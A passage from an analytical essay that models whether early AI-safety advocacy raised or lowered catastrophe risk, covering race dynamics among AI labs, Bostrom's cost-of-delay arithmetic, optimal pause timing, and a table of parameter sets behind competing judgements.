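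The gap between 75 and 4.1 percent is also much larger than the race penalty for the early community. That gap compares a race with perfect coordination, and nobody thinks Google, Meta and the others would have coordinated perfectly if no one had warned them about AI. The penalty should compare the race that happened with the race that would have happened without the early work. Gan finds that adding companies makes each one race harder, so if the early work led to three leading laboratories instead of two, the penalty is above 1. Its exact size depends on how hard those two would have raced.

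It matters which company leads, as well as how many compete. A careful company that is ahead can use its lead to do extra testing. Bostrom thinks this kind of pause has fewer drawbacks than one imposed by governments, since it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that nobody can say who is ahead, and that the lead is at most a few months. In Gan's model, when one company slows to the pace that would suit all of them, its rivals slow down too, but not all the way to that pace.

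If having a more careful company among the leaders cuts the risk by a tenth, while the extra competition raises it by a quarter, the net race penalty is 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125. With the middle estimates for D and Δ, the risk is just over 20 percent, almost exactly what it would have been without the early work.

The race penalty could still fall below 1 if the concern that the early community spread eventually persuades governments to impose a common limit on speed. The community would then have reduced the race more than its companies increased it. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the ability to hold back as a separate requirement for safe AI, alongside progress on safety research and the ability to judge risks. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties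 and no limit on speed, and in Gan's model the companies would race just as fast under it.

### The cost of delay to people alive today

So far the model has left out any harm from a later arrival. Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* did much to spread the warning, now argues that delay does great harm. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from causes that a well-behaved superintelligence might cure. He compares our position to that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

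His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

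That compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When people can wait for safety research to reduce the risk, the best choice is usually a short delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates that if the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months when the risk falls by a tenth each year, 2.6 years when it falls by half each year, and 1.3 years when it falls by 90 percent each year. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause briefly before using it widely.

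The same reasoning can be applied to the model above. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, a little under 0.8 percent of humanity. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay lets safety effort grow and cuts the risk by about a twentieth. If the risk is 20 percent, the delay lowers it by about one percentage point, which on average saves 82 million lives and loses about 50 million. If the risk is 10 percent, the delay saves 41 million and loses 56 million. Delay saves more lives than it loses when the risk is above roughly 13 percent, which is in the middle of the experts' estimates.

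Bostrom's formal model makes delay look more harmful than this. It assumes that everyone has the same one in 40 chance of dying each year, which is more than three times the actual rate because most people alive are not yet old. With his figure, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about a third.

Bostrom's calculation also counts only people who are already alive. He deliberately left the interests of future generations for later work and warned that deciding which date is best overall would require considering other factors. If future generations count fully, a small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify a very long delay, as he argued in 2003. Even among people alive today, many would give up some years of life to make it more likely that their grandchildren, and humanity, survive.

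*On the Value of Advancing Progress*, an essay published by Forethought, gives another reason why speeding up progress may be worth less than it seems. If humanity will end on a fixed date, faster progress gives people better lives for longer before then. But if some technology will cause the end soon after its discovery, faster progress also brings the end forward by the same amount of time. The early community feared that AI was such a technology.

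The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite position to Bostrom. Its scenario *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the model, ten years would allow five doublings of safety effort, which would cut a risk of 20 percent to 11.8 percent. The delay would save about 655 million lives on average, but roughly 550 million people would die of ordinary causes that superintelligence might have cured. Because the two figures are close, the choice depends mainly on how much weight future generations get.

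For the early community, Bostrom's argument means that Δ has benefits as well as harms. It gives less support to the race, because his advice depends on someone being able to slow down at the end, and companies that are racing one another will find that hard. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, including by moving the work to less careful countries or to the military.

### What each view needs

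For each of the main judgements on the early work, the table gives an example set of numbers that would support it. Other combinations could support the same judgements.

| Judgement | D | Δ | Race penalty | Risk, against 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good, through lost time | 2 | 5 | 1 | 23.4% |
| More harm than good, through the race | 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 22.5% |
| More good than harm | 5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 17.4% |
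| The race was coming anyway, but the safety field wasn't | 3 | 0 | 1 | 17.1% |
| Both were coming anyway | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% |
| Nobody can tell | 3 | 1 | Between 1 and 1.25 | 18.0% to 22.5% |

Critics who rely on lost time need Δ to be larger than D, which is hard to defend on the estimates above. Their stronger argument is that the community made the race fiercer, which requires only a small penalty. But they then have to estimate how the remaining companies would have behaved, and how hard Google and Meta would have raced each other is as uncertain as any number in the model.

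Defenders need both a large D and a small race penalty. They can consistently argue that the companies were more replaceable than the warnings. It is harder to argue both that Anthropic and OpenAI matter a great deal because they are more careful than their rivals and that founding them added hardly any competition.

The table doesn't cover the main concern of critics who worry about concentrated power. The model measures only the risk of a catastrophe, so a world in which AI is safe but a few companies control it counts as a complete success.
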